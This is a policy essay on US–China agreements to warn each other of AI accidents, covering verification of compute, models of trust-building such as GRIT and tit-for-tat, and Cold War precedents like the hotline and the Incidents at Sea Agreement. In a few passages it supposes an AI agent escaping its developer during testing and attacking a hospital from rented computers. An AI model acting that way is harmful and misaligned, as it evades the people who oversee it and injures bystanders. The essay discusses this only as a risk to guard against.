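Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for computing use, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because these cannot settle any of the main questions alone.

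A determined state could probably get round the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

Several papers from 2026 add detail on the technical side:

- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", although inspectors cannot watch continuously. It cites an earlier judgement by Wasil and colleagues (2024) that such inspection needed some further research but no fundamental breakthrough.
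- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track chips and enforce limits on them. It assesses only whether they are technically feasible and leaves out objections based on law, commerce and sovereignty, which are the kind that sank many of Coe and Vaynman's cases.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) asks how inspectors could check a ban on certain research, but leaves open where the boundary of the banned research should lie. An incident agreement without a trigger has the same gap.

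All these methods could work perfectly and still not reveal an accident. Suppose a treaty limited the size of the models each country could train, and sensors confirmed that a laboratory had complied. Its model could still escape during a test and attack a hospital, and it might do so from a few rented computers, far below the scale the sensors are meant to monitor.

AI has no equivalent of the measurements that made nuclear inspection persuasive. To verify compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a detector that could tell two types of missile apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard. Researchers are studying how AI models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce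 evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

The three layers that rely on people also apply to incident reports, with the limitations already described. One technical proposal may apply too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without either side having to trust the other's chips. The paper is about checking how companies use their computers, but an agent that escapes over the internet has to use the data centre's connection, so a sealed record could later help confirm when the agent got out and when its developer cut it off.

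That would help to show that a warning was authentic, but not that the warnings were complete, because the method does not cover undeclared computers and someone would first have to know which part of the record to open. The governments would also have to install the equipment before the accident.

Harack (2026) is optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. This is plausible within a few years for rules on computing. The best methods now available for checking incident reports are logs from victims, direct questions and people willing to talk.

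### Whether to start without verification

The argument for starting a warning agreement now is that a breach would do limited harm. The agreement doesn't restrict AI development, so if one country hides its accidents, the other knows about as much as it would have known with no agreement. By contrast, if China secretly broke a limit on AI development while the United States obeyed it, the United States would fall behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that this danger grows during a pause, because as computing power increases, a secret project catches up with the paused frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, cooperation can last only until month 18.9.

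The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security, according to Harack and colleagues. By contrast, states did not agree to ban chemical weapons until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. If states waited for reliable detection of AI emergencies before opening an incident channel, they might wait just as long. They also cannot estimate a partner's reporting rate until the partner has sent some reports.

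The case against unverified promises begins with the same convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 before running a large, secret biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. An unverified promise may also be worse than none if it makes the recipient careless. In the invented example of 100 months, the chance of an accident in any month is 20%. After a month without a warning, the estimated chance that an accident occurred should fall to about 11%, since 10 of the 90 silent months contained one. If the partner never reports anything, the estimate should stay at 20%. Officials who took silence as an all-clear and moved their analysts to other work would be less safe than before the agreement.

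An honest government is also at a disadvantage if its rival is dishonest, because it admits to embarrassing failures and gives away hints about its models but receives nothing in return. If it discovers the dishonesty after two years, opponents at home will have a good argument against any further agreement with that rival. A government that has enjoyed two years without checks may also resist adding them later.

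On balance, these objections are reasons to limit the first agreement, not to postpone it. The governments can limit the duty to report to accidents that outsiders have a fair chance of detecting, and each can keep watching the other as before. If the warnings are short, the governments have fairly little to lose and so need to assume less good faith. Work on detection should begin at the same time, because Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on computing would need at least a year of preparation before full verification, and emergencies are harder to verify.

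The governments should also decide in advance what would lead them to demand more. A reasonable threshold would be two accidents in a year that one side discovered and that the other demonstrably knew about but gave no warning of. A single case could be a bureaucratic failure, and a lower threshold would encourage both sides to treat every late message as a betrayal.

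## How reciprocity builds trust with a hesitant partner

A government that joins a warning agreement before it can check the other side's reports is betting on its partner's good faith. How much good faith it needs depends on what it could lose. Let b be the value of an agreement that the partner keeps, c the cost of one that the partner exploits, and 0 the value of staying out. If the partner will keep its word with probability p, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is above zero when:

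p > c / (b + c)

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold. Suppose b = 3. An untrustworthy partner can do little harm with a channel used only for short warnings, so c might be 1 and the threshold 25%. If engineers also exchange logs from unreleased models, c might be 9 and the threshold 75%. Exchanging logs would probably make the agreement more valuable too, but even if b also rose to 9, the threshold would be 50%.

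Short messages and narrow triggers keep c low. To expand a limited channel, the two governments also have to raise p, which each can do only by watching what the other does.

### What a gesture reveals

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 25% chance that Washington is trustworthy, and Washington then makes a cooperative gesture. The officials should ask how likely each kind of government would have been to make it. Say that a trustworthy government would do so with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives:

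new belief = 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)]

With p = 0.25, the new belief is about 47%. A second similar gesture raises it to 70% and a third to 86%, which is above the threshold for the deep agreement. A trustworthy government would miss such a gesture 20% of the time and an untrustworthy one 70%, so a single failure after three successes would cut the belief from 86% to 64%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the gestures are independent, meaning that for a government of either kind, making one gesture does not make the next more likely. Real gestures are often made together. In September each government accepted a dialogue and a channel in the same document for the same summit, so an observer should count the two as little more than one gesture. If a single decision produced all three gestures in the example, the belief should rise no further than 47%.

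A cooperative step gives officials reason to trust the other government more only if a trustworthy government would have been more likely to take it than an untrustworthy one.

### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when a gesture can distinguish a benign state from a hostile one. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model. In it, two states meet twice, and each knows only its own type. A benign state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it. Being exploited hurts both types equally.

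If little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state cooperates too, hoping to exploit its partner later when more is at stake. If a great deal is at stake, even a benign state may not dare to cooperate. But a hostile state always has an extra reason to defect, because it alone gains from exploiting a partner. Kydd showed that, as a result, there is always a middle range of stakes at which only benign states cooperate. In theory, states can always start building trust this way, but the less they trust each other, the smaller the first stakes have to be.

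Offensive realists reject this. They argue that no state can know another's intentions with confidence, so each must plan for the worst.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. They paired the players at random, gave each a benign or hostile set of payoffs, and told them that the chance of a benign partner was a third, a half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from a fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

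Cooperative gestures did carry more information when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, a cooperative move should have raised an observer's belief that the player was benign from 50% to those same percentages. The illustrative gesture above would raise that belief from 50% to 73%, so it corresponds to a gesture made at middling stakes.

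Pairs of benign players also cooperated most in the second round when first-round stakes were medium, as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated far less often than the theory implies. Their highest cooperation rate was just over 40% across all levels of trust combined, and 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at medium stakes.

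Some of the failure came from needless pessimism. Benign players defected in 43% of the first rounds in which cooperating would have given them a higher payoff. Under conditions that favoured reassurance, benign players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

The students in the experiment played for a dollar and could not talk to each other, so they are a rough stand-in for governments. Officials can explain their gestures and repeat them for years, which should help build trust, but they also have more to lose and more colleagues urging caution. The experiment is decent evidence that gestures of moderate cost work best. It also suggests that beliefs may rise more slowly than Bayes' rule implies.

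### Osgood's method

The psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed a practical way to begin, in a 1962 book called *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Osgood named it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A government using it proceeds as follows:

1. It announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension.
2. It describes each conciliatory step before taking it and invites the rival to respond in some form, without making the step depend on a response.
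3. It carries out the step as announced, in a way that the rival can observe.
4. It keeps the steps small and reversible and retains its ability to defend itself.
5. It continues for a considerable time, even if the rival does not answer or relations worsen elsewhere.
6. If the rival reciprocates, it takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival exploits a step, it retaliates to a similar degree and then tries again.

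In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn summarises the idea and adds that each step has to be large and clear enough to persuade the rival that something has really changed. This is an informal version of Kydd's middle range. Osgood's advice to persist suits a partner that is undecided, since ministries that are still arguing may need months to answer a gesture they welcome.

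### Tit-for-tat and its weakness

Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous when Anatol Rapoport submitted it to a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and it won. Axelrod had invited researchers to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each match lasted exactly 200 moves. Players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

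Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how two tit-for-tat players can end up taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake can leave both defecting. Over a long match with rare, random errors, they spend about a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of cooperation and defection. They average 2.25 points a round, no better than if both had chosen their moves by coin toss.

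Mistakes would be common in a warning agreement. A company might report late, a message might reach an empty office, or an intelligence agency might blame the wrong laboratory. If Washington answered a late Chinese warning by delaying its own, and Beijing then delayed its next one, a single clerical error could end the exchange of warnings.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of 100 strategies to see which would survive such errors. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's* (2015) recounts that they drew 99 at random and added one that was almost pure tit-for-tat. Near-tit-for-tat eventually declined, and a more generous version drove out everything else. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and it forgives a defection with probability:

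q = min{ (2R − S − T) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P) }

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. With Axelrod's payoffs, the first fraction is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so q is 1/3 and a generous player should overlook one defection in three.

A player who defects once against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other player answers with one defection, the offender loses 3 points in the next round. Retaliation therefore deters defection only if it comes at least two-thirds of the time, so at most 1/3 of defections can go unanswered. The other fraction in the formula sets a looser limit, which stops a player from profiting by defecting in every round.

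The rule allows less forgiveness when some breaches go unnoticed, because an undiscovered breach has in effect already been forgiven. With the same payoffs, a government that discovers 80% of its partner's omissions can overlook at most one in six of those it finds and still deter cheating. If it discovers fewer than two-thirds, answering each one with a single defection will not be enough, and it would have to defect for longer or detect more omissions. Patience with late messages therefore depends partly on the detection work that the two governments do separately.

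*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Nowak, 2013) examines games in which players take turns. These games resemble incident warnings more closely than games with simultaneous moves do, since two countries seldom have accidents on the same day. The study covered every strategy that a simple machine with one or two internal states could follow, and it added random errors. The strategy that dominated a successful alliance of cooperators defects once after a defection, then tries cooperating again even if the other player has not. It sometimes loses points in the short run but gains over a long match.

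### GRIT in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, spent years testing GRIT with colleagues. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who was really following a script.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, first sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. For ten rounds the scripted opponent cooperated half the time. For the next ten it used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, from competitors as well as cooperators. This result helps distinguish GRIT from unconditional cooperation, which critics often treat as the same thing.

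In an experiment with 96 people, moving first was less risky than it looks. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) varied who moved first and found that GRIT produced more cooperation than the control condition, even when subjects could see their opponent's cooperative move before deciding whether to exploit it.

The wording of an offer to cooperate also mattered. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had the scripted opponent pass a handwritten note to some of 48 subjects. One version promised cooperation if the subject cooperated, which is the kind of offer governments usually write. The other was unconditional and said, in effect, that the writer would cooperate because both players needed that to score well. Both notes worked better than no note, and the unconditional one worked best.

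Retaliation also seems to work best when it matches the provocation. In an experiment with 60 women by Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), subjects could fine an opponent ten points, and the opponent could respond with a fine of zero, five, ten or twenty. When the opponent later began promising to cooperate, subjects who had been fined ten points in return were more cooperative at first than those who had been fined five or twenty.

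However, GRIT can invite exploitation. In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) told 80 players that the game represented an arms race. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, particularly when the scripted player explained its moves, but players also took advantage of it more often. Explanations reduced the players' deception. Betz thought that GRIT might need changes to prevent exploitation, but combining it with tit-for-tat brought no benefit in a later game with 120 players.

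The experiments agree well enough to take the direction of the effect seriously, but they can't show how large it would be between governments. The scripted opponent never had hidden motives or a legislature to answer to. In most of these games, every player could also see at once whether the other had cooperated, whereas a ministry can hide an accident.

### Reciprocity between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

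Political scientists use event data to test for reciprocity among real governments. They use news reports to score each country's actions towards another, from very hostile to very friendly, and arrange the scores by date. They then check whether country A's recent behaviour helps predict country B's, after accounting for B's own past behaviour. If it doesn't, B may be acting from bureaucratic habit.

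Most early studies of reciprocity between states covered only the two superpowers. Goldstein and Freeman (1991) criticised them in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* for measurement errors and for leaving out China. In *Three-Way Street*, they argue that game theory, psychology and statistical work all support the same strategy, in which a state takes a cooperative initiative and then responds in kind. They found that the American, Soviet and Chinese governments did reciprocate from 1948 to 1989, and that their relations improved in the later decades of that period by "two steps forward, one step back".

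Later work also found reciprocity between states with far worse relations. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied similar methods to computer-coded event data for 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict.

This evidence is encouraging but incomplete for a government considering a first gesture to Beijing. States reciprocate hostility as well as friendliness, so the same statistics also give reason to expect Beijing to retaliate against new chip controls. A common cause, such as a war elsewhere, can lead two governments to change course at the same time, which can look like one responding to the other. Event data also record only what reporters noticed, so they omit warnings that a government decided not to send.

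### Three unilateral steps

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. The Soviet press printed the speech, Moscow stopped jamming American radio broadcasts, and on 20 June the two governments agreed to set up their hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Washington and Moscow then made reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops facing each other in central Europe.

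The episode looks like GRIT working almost perfectly, but the United States gave up little, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and had no urgent need for another. The Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both leaders badly, and their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The speech probably brought forward an agreement that both men already wanted. They could not agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests and covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

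In the summer of 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration refused. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of tests, and it wanted to go on testing new American warheads. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and in 1986 let private American scientists set up earthquake-measuring equipment near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, after a pause of more than 18 months.

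Gorbachev followed most of Osgood's rules when he paused testing. He announced the pause, carried it out, invited a response and persisted. But the Americans thought a hostile Soviet leader would have been about as likely as a sincere one to make the same offer, since pausing after a round of tests sacrificed little and might stop an American programme. By Bayes' rule, the offer therefore gave them little evidence of his intentions. Reciprocating would also have meant giving up tests that Washington valued. Kydd credits Gorbachev's later steps, which involved greater sacrifices, with changing American minds. In December 1988, for example, he promised to cut half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from eastern Europe, which a leader planning an attack would have been unlikely to do.

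On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from surface ships, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to respond. Gorbachev announced comparable steps eight days later, and neither leader waited for a treaty.

Bush was giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose as the Soviet army left central Europe. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments also worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Because there was no verification, American officials later complained that they could not confirm that Russia had kept all its promises.

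These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Moscow reciprocated in 1963 and 1991, when it already wanted the outcome and could respond without giving up much, but Washington did not reciprocate in 1985, when doing so meant stopping a programme it wanted to continue. A government opening an exchange on AI should therefore choose a first step that its rival can match easily.

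### First moves on AI

Either government could begin without waiting for the other. It could name its contact, hold a drill, publish the list of events it intends to report, or send the first real warning. These gestures would change the partner's belief about it and give the partner something to answer. The government would learn about its partner from those answers, not from its own gestures.

The table gives invented probabilities for five gestures. The last column shows an observer's belief after one gesture, starting from 25%.

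| Gesture | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact | 95% | 85% | 27% |
| Warn of an accident already in the press | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Hold a joint drill | 80% | 60% | 31% |
| Publish its own triggers | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Warn of a serious accident that the other side had not noticed | 50% | 5% | 77% |

On these numbers, naming a contact barely moves the belief, but refusing to name one would cut it from 25% to 10%.

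A government that publishes its reporting triggers constrains itself to some extent, because foreign officials and journalists can later check an unreported event against the list. Beijing could adapt the classification it already uses for cyber incidents. Washington would have to write a list from scratch, since U.S. state laws define incidents too narrowly. Either government could publish its list without the other's agreement.

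The most informative gesture is an honest warning about a serious accident that the rival would not otherwise have discovered. A government that intended to hide its failures would rarely volunteer one. It might disclose a trivial case to earn credit it could use later, as a hostile state does in Kydd's model when the stakes are low. The recipient should therefore check that the accident happened and give more credit the more embarrassing it was.

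A government can schedule every step except such a warning. Washington might announce in January that it will name an office that month, publish its triggers in February, and run a drill in March that Chinese officials are welcome to attend. In line with Lindskold and Finch's result, the announcement should promise that the United States will take these steps whether or not China does. If Beijing names its own office in reply, Washington could offer something larger, such as a joint review of an old accident.

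Retaliation needs more care here than in a laboratory game. If China hid an accident, a tit-for-tat response of hiding an American one could hurt the United States, because Beijing might mistake an unexplained accident for an attack. A better response is to send Beijing a written question, withhold optional technical detail and postpone the next planned step, while still sending warnings of immediate danger. When an accident looks like an attack, the sender gains from warning its partner even if the partner never reciprocates.

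### Reasons not to go first

A partner can accept every gesture and offer nothing in return. Betz's players did this often enough that a government should decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. If it loses 0.2, in the units used earlier, on each of four small steps, it risks 0.8 in total. If an agreement would then bring a net gain of 3, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 21%. After perhaps six months without a reply, the government could stop adding steps but keep those that help its own staff, such as the contact office and the drills.

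It is harder to prevent a rival from misreading a gesture. A friendly speech would not remove Wu Xinbo's suspicion that American talks on AI are meant to slow China down, and some American officials would see a Chinese list of triggers as an attempt to get information about American models. The safest early gestures are those in which a state gives something without requesting anything. Publishing a list or sending a warning with practical advice does this better than declaring a moratorium, which the rival can suspect is a trap, as Washington did in 1985.

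Opponents at home would also attack a president who told Beijing about an American failure and heard nothing back. That criticism would make the gesture more credible, because Chinese officials could read it in the American press and see that the president had accepted political harm to make the gesture. American officials would see much less of any argument inside the Chinese leadership, so a Chinese gesture that carried the same political risk might earn less credit.

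One way around the problem is to choose measures that are worth taking whatever the other country does. A federal rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents within hours would help officials protect American hospitals. It would also make it harder for the US government to claim ignorance later, which a government planning to conceal accidents would not want. The rule could therefore give Chinese observers some reassurance, even if nobody in Washington presented it as a concession.

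The trade dispute may be the most immediate obstacle, since the same officials handle both trade and AI. A gesture made in the week of 10 January, when the trade truce expires, would look like a bargaining move, and a tariff announced the next day might cancel its effect. Publishing the dates of the AI steps well in advance would help separate them from the trade calendar, as would assigning the steps to a technical office. Osgood's advice to continue despite tension elsewhere applies here.

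Reciprocity will not help if Beijing is withholding agreement to a duty to notify to win looser chip controls. Chinese officials might then trust Washington's warnings completely and still decline to sign until they get those concessions. A partner held back by mistrust should become a little more cooperative after each unilateral gesture, while one that is bargaining will accept the gesture and bring up chips again.

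## How the Soviet Union came to accept crisis agreements

In July 1962 the Soviet Union endorsed the American idea of better communications between heads of government, but only as one clause in a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament. An official American history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) describes the Soviet measures as "not separable from the rest of the Soviet program". General disarmament was a distant prospect, so this condition amounted to a refusal. Less than nine months later, the Soviet Union accepted the link as a separate measure.

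Soviet leaders signed several arrangements that they had first refused, ignored or tied to something else. The table lists seven that took effect and one that both governments signed but never carried out. The delay is the time from the first formal proposal to signature.

| Agreement | First proposal | First reply | Signed | Delay | What changed in between | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
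| Hotline | US, April 1962 | Yes, but only within general disarmament | June 1963 | 14 months | Cuban missile crisis; a separate American offer | Wars of 1967 and 1973, among others |
| Nuclear accidents | Arms talks, late 1969 | Interest, with an extra Soviet demand | September 1971 | 22 months | Negotiators separated it from missile limits | Missile-test notices |
| Incidents at Sea | US, March 1968 | Rebuff, then agreement to talk in November 1970 | May 1972 | 4 years 2 months | A larger Soviet navy, collisions, better relations | Protests and annual reviews |
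| On-site inspection (Stockholm) | NATO, January 1984 | Refusal, on grounds of spying | September 1986 | 2 years 8 months | Gorbachev | First inspection in August 1987 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US senators, November 1983 | No centres, but a faster hotline | September 1987 | 3 years 10 months | Gorbachev; the 1985 Geneva summit | Missile notices; cyber messages from 2013 |
| Launch notification | US, November 1982 | Left inside stalled arms talks | May 1988 | 5 years 6 months | Gorbachev; the new centres | Notices at least 24 hours before launches |
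| Open Skies | US, July 1955 | Refusal, on grounds of spying | March 1992 | 36 years 8 months | Satellites; the end of the Cold War | More than 1,500 flights |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | US and Russia, September 1998 | Agreement in principle | June 2000 | 21 months | Plans became a signed text | None; it never opened |

### The hotline

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, liked the idea of a direct link well before his government accepted one. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev in 1960, and Khrushchev was interested. He privately expressed interest again before Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962.

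The Cuban missile crisis that October showed both leaders how slowly their messages moved. The Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one message from Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). Khrushchev broadcast one of his replies on Radio Moscow because diplomats would have taken too long to deliver it (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*).

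On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a paper listing several ways to reduce the risk of war, which governments could adopt "either as a group or separately". Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, accepted one of them, the hotline, on 5 April 1963. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that this surprised US officials, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis. By 9 April the two delegations were meeting to work out the details, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*. Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University cannot have caused the Soviet acceptance, because he gave it two months later.

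The crisis and the separate offer probably both mattered. The crisis made the link urgent, and the offer let Moscow accept it without giving up its position on disarmament. No Soviet document now public shows which mattered more.

The terms required little of either side. Washington and Moscow each paid for the section of telegraph line nearest its own territory, and they split the cost of the rest. Each supplied the tapes needed to decode the messages it sent, so neither had to expose the codes it used elsewhere. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step".

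The memorandum says the link is for emergencies but does not define the term. The American paper had argued that listing every case in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. The memorandum resembles the US–China texts of September 2026 in this respect. But it also has an annex that sets out the circuits, the equipment and the division of costs, and it makes each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for the AI channel.

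### What leaders did with it

Neither the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, nor President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline during the three weeks of rising tension before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Once fighting began on 5 June, they exchanged 19 messages in six days, Simon and Simon found. Kosygin started every exchange except one. The Americans also used the line to resend a telegram from their secretary of state.

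Johnson started that exchange on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. He told Kosygin about the attack and explained that the forces he was sending to the scene would only investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Of the hotline exchanges of 1967, this one is the closest to a warning about an AI accident, because it was meant to stop a rival from mistaking an unusual event for an attack.

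Another exchange succeeded because Soviet officials could check the American denial. Soviet newspapers had repeated Egyptian claims that American aircraft were taking part in the war. Johnson objected on 6 June, telling Kosygin "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked their own ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no such flights, and Soviet newspapers stopped repeating the accusation.

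On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threat in reply, but he ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. Miller concludes that the hotline briefly made the crisis worse. He also quotes Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, on using it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

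The hotline was also faster than Moscow's communication with its own diplomats. On 6 June Soviet diplomats in New York were negotiating a ceasefire while their instructions from Moscow lagged behind. A deputy foreign minister finally rang them on an unprotected telephone line to say that new orders were coming. A quick link between leaders is of limited use if the people who must carry out their decisions get their orders hours later. The same would apply to engineers trying to contain an AI agent.

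By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster than the hotline. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them by hotline. They exchanged five of those eight on 23 October, when Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire, and the other three on 26 and 27 October, after the United States raised the alert level of its forces.

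Simon and Simon argue that leaders chose the slower line because it had come to stand for good faith, as its messages were private and passed only between the two leaders. Their evidence is suggestive, but they had few Soviet sources and studied two crises that both ended well. They also found that this trust wore out in both wars, as American assurances lost their force while Israel kept fighting.

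### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed, obstructed and sometimes bumped each other. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet captains may have changed their behaviour before their government agreed to talks. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports a marked fall in incidents from late 1968 through 1969, which it attributes partly to American complaints. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels.

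Redden and Saunders give three main reasons for Soviet acceptance. Both governments had come to fear that a clash between large groups of ships could spread faster than either could control. Soviet spy ships and aircraft now operated near American forces and coasts, so they needed the same protection as their American counterparts. Relations were also improving generally. Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most but say there is too little information to weigh the reasons precisely.

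A Soviet interpreter privately gave the Americans a more specific explanation, that the admirals worried about young officers who lacked the maturity and skill to command ships near the US Navy. This is one person's remark, but it fits two collisions in 1970. In April a Soviet warship collided with an American destroyer, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In November, the month Moscow agreed to talk, another Soviet warship hit the British carrier *Ark Royal*, and two Soviet sailors were lost.

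Naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned simulated attacks. Each navy was to send information about incidents through its attaché in the other capital, and the two were to meet every year to review how the rules were working. The Americans, for their part, refused to include encounters between submarines.

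The annual review kept the agreement going when relations collapsed. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet government might call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the delegation went but declined the lavish hospitality. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

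After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the US Navy protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviet officers eager to repair the damage. A veteran of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the rest of the armed forces. It is easier to keep a state in an agreement if a department of its government would lose standing when the agreement ended.

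### Whether incidents became rarer

American officials and historians agree that incidents at sea fell after 1972, but they offer few numbers. Winkler describes a substantial drop in the first decade. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no count.

Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between American ships and aircraft and those of the Soviet Union or its clients in the period leading up to the agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's description of the book. Without a matching count for the years after 1972, that figure cannot show how far incidents fell. It also counts a dangerous ramming the same as a close pass by an aircraft.

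The agreement gave both navies a reason to record incidents they might once have ignored, so better reporting could hide a real fall in incidents. Other changes could make the agreement look more effective than it was, since the United States was leaving Vietnam and relations were improving. The temporary drop in 1968 and 1969 shows that the numbers could fall without any agreement.

McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, accepts that incidents fell dramatically but objects that Winkler used virtually no Russian sources. A Soviet list of incidents might blame the Americans for many of the same encounters. The agreement probably did reduce dangerous behaviour, and the best evidence is that complaints about specific behaviour led to changes. Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and that his own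 pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

### From a line to a duty

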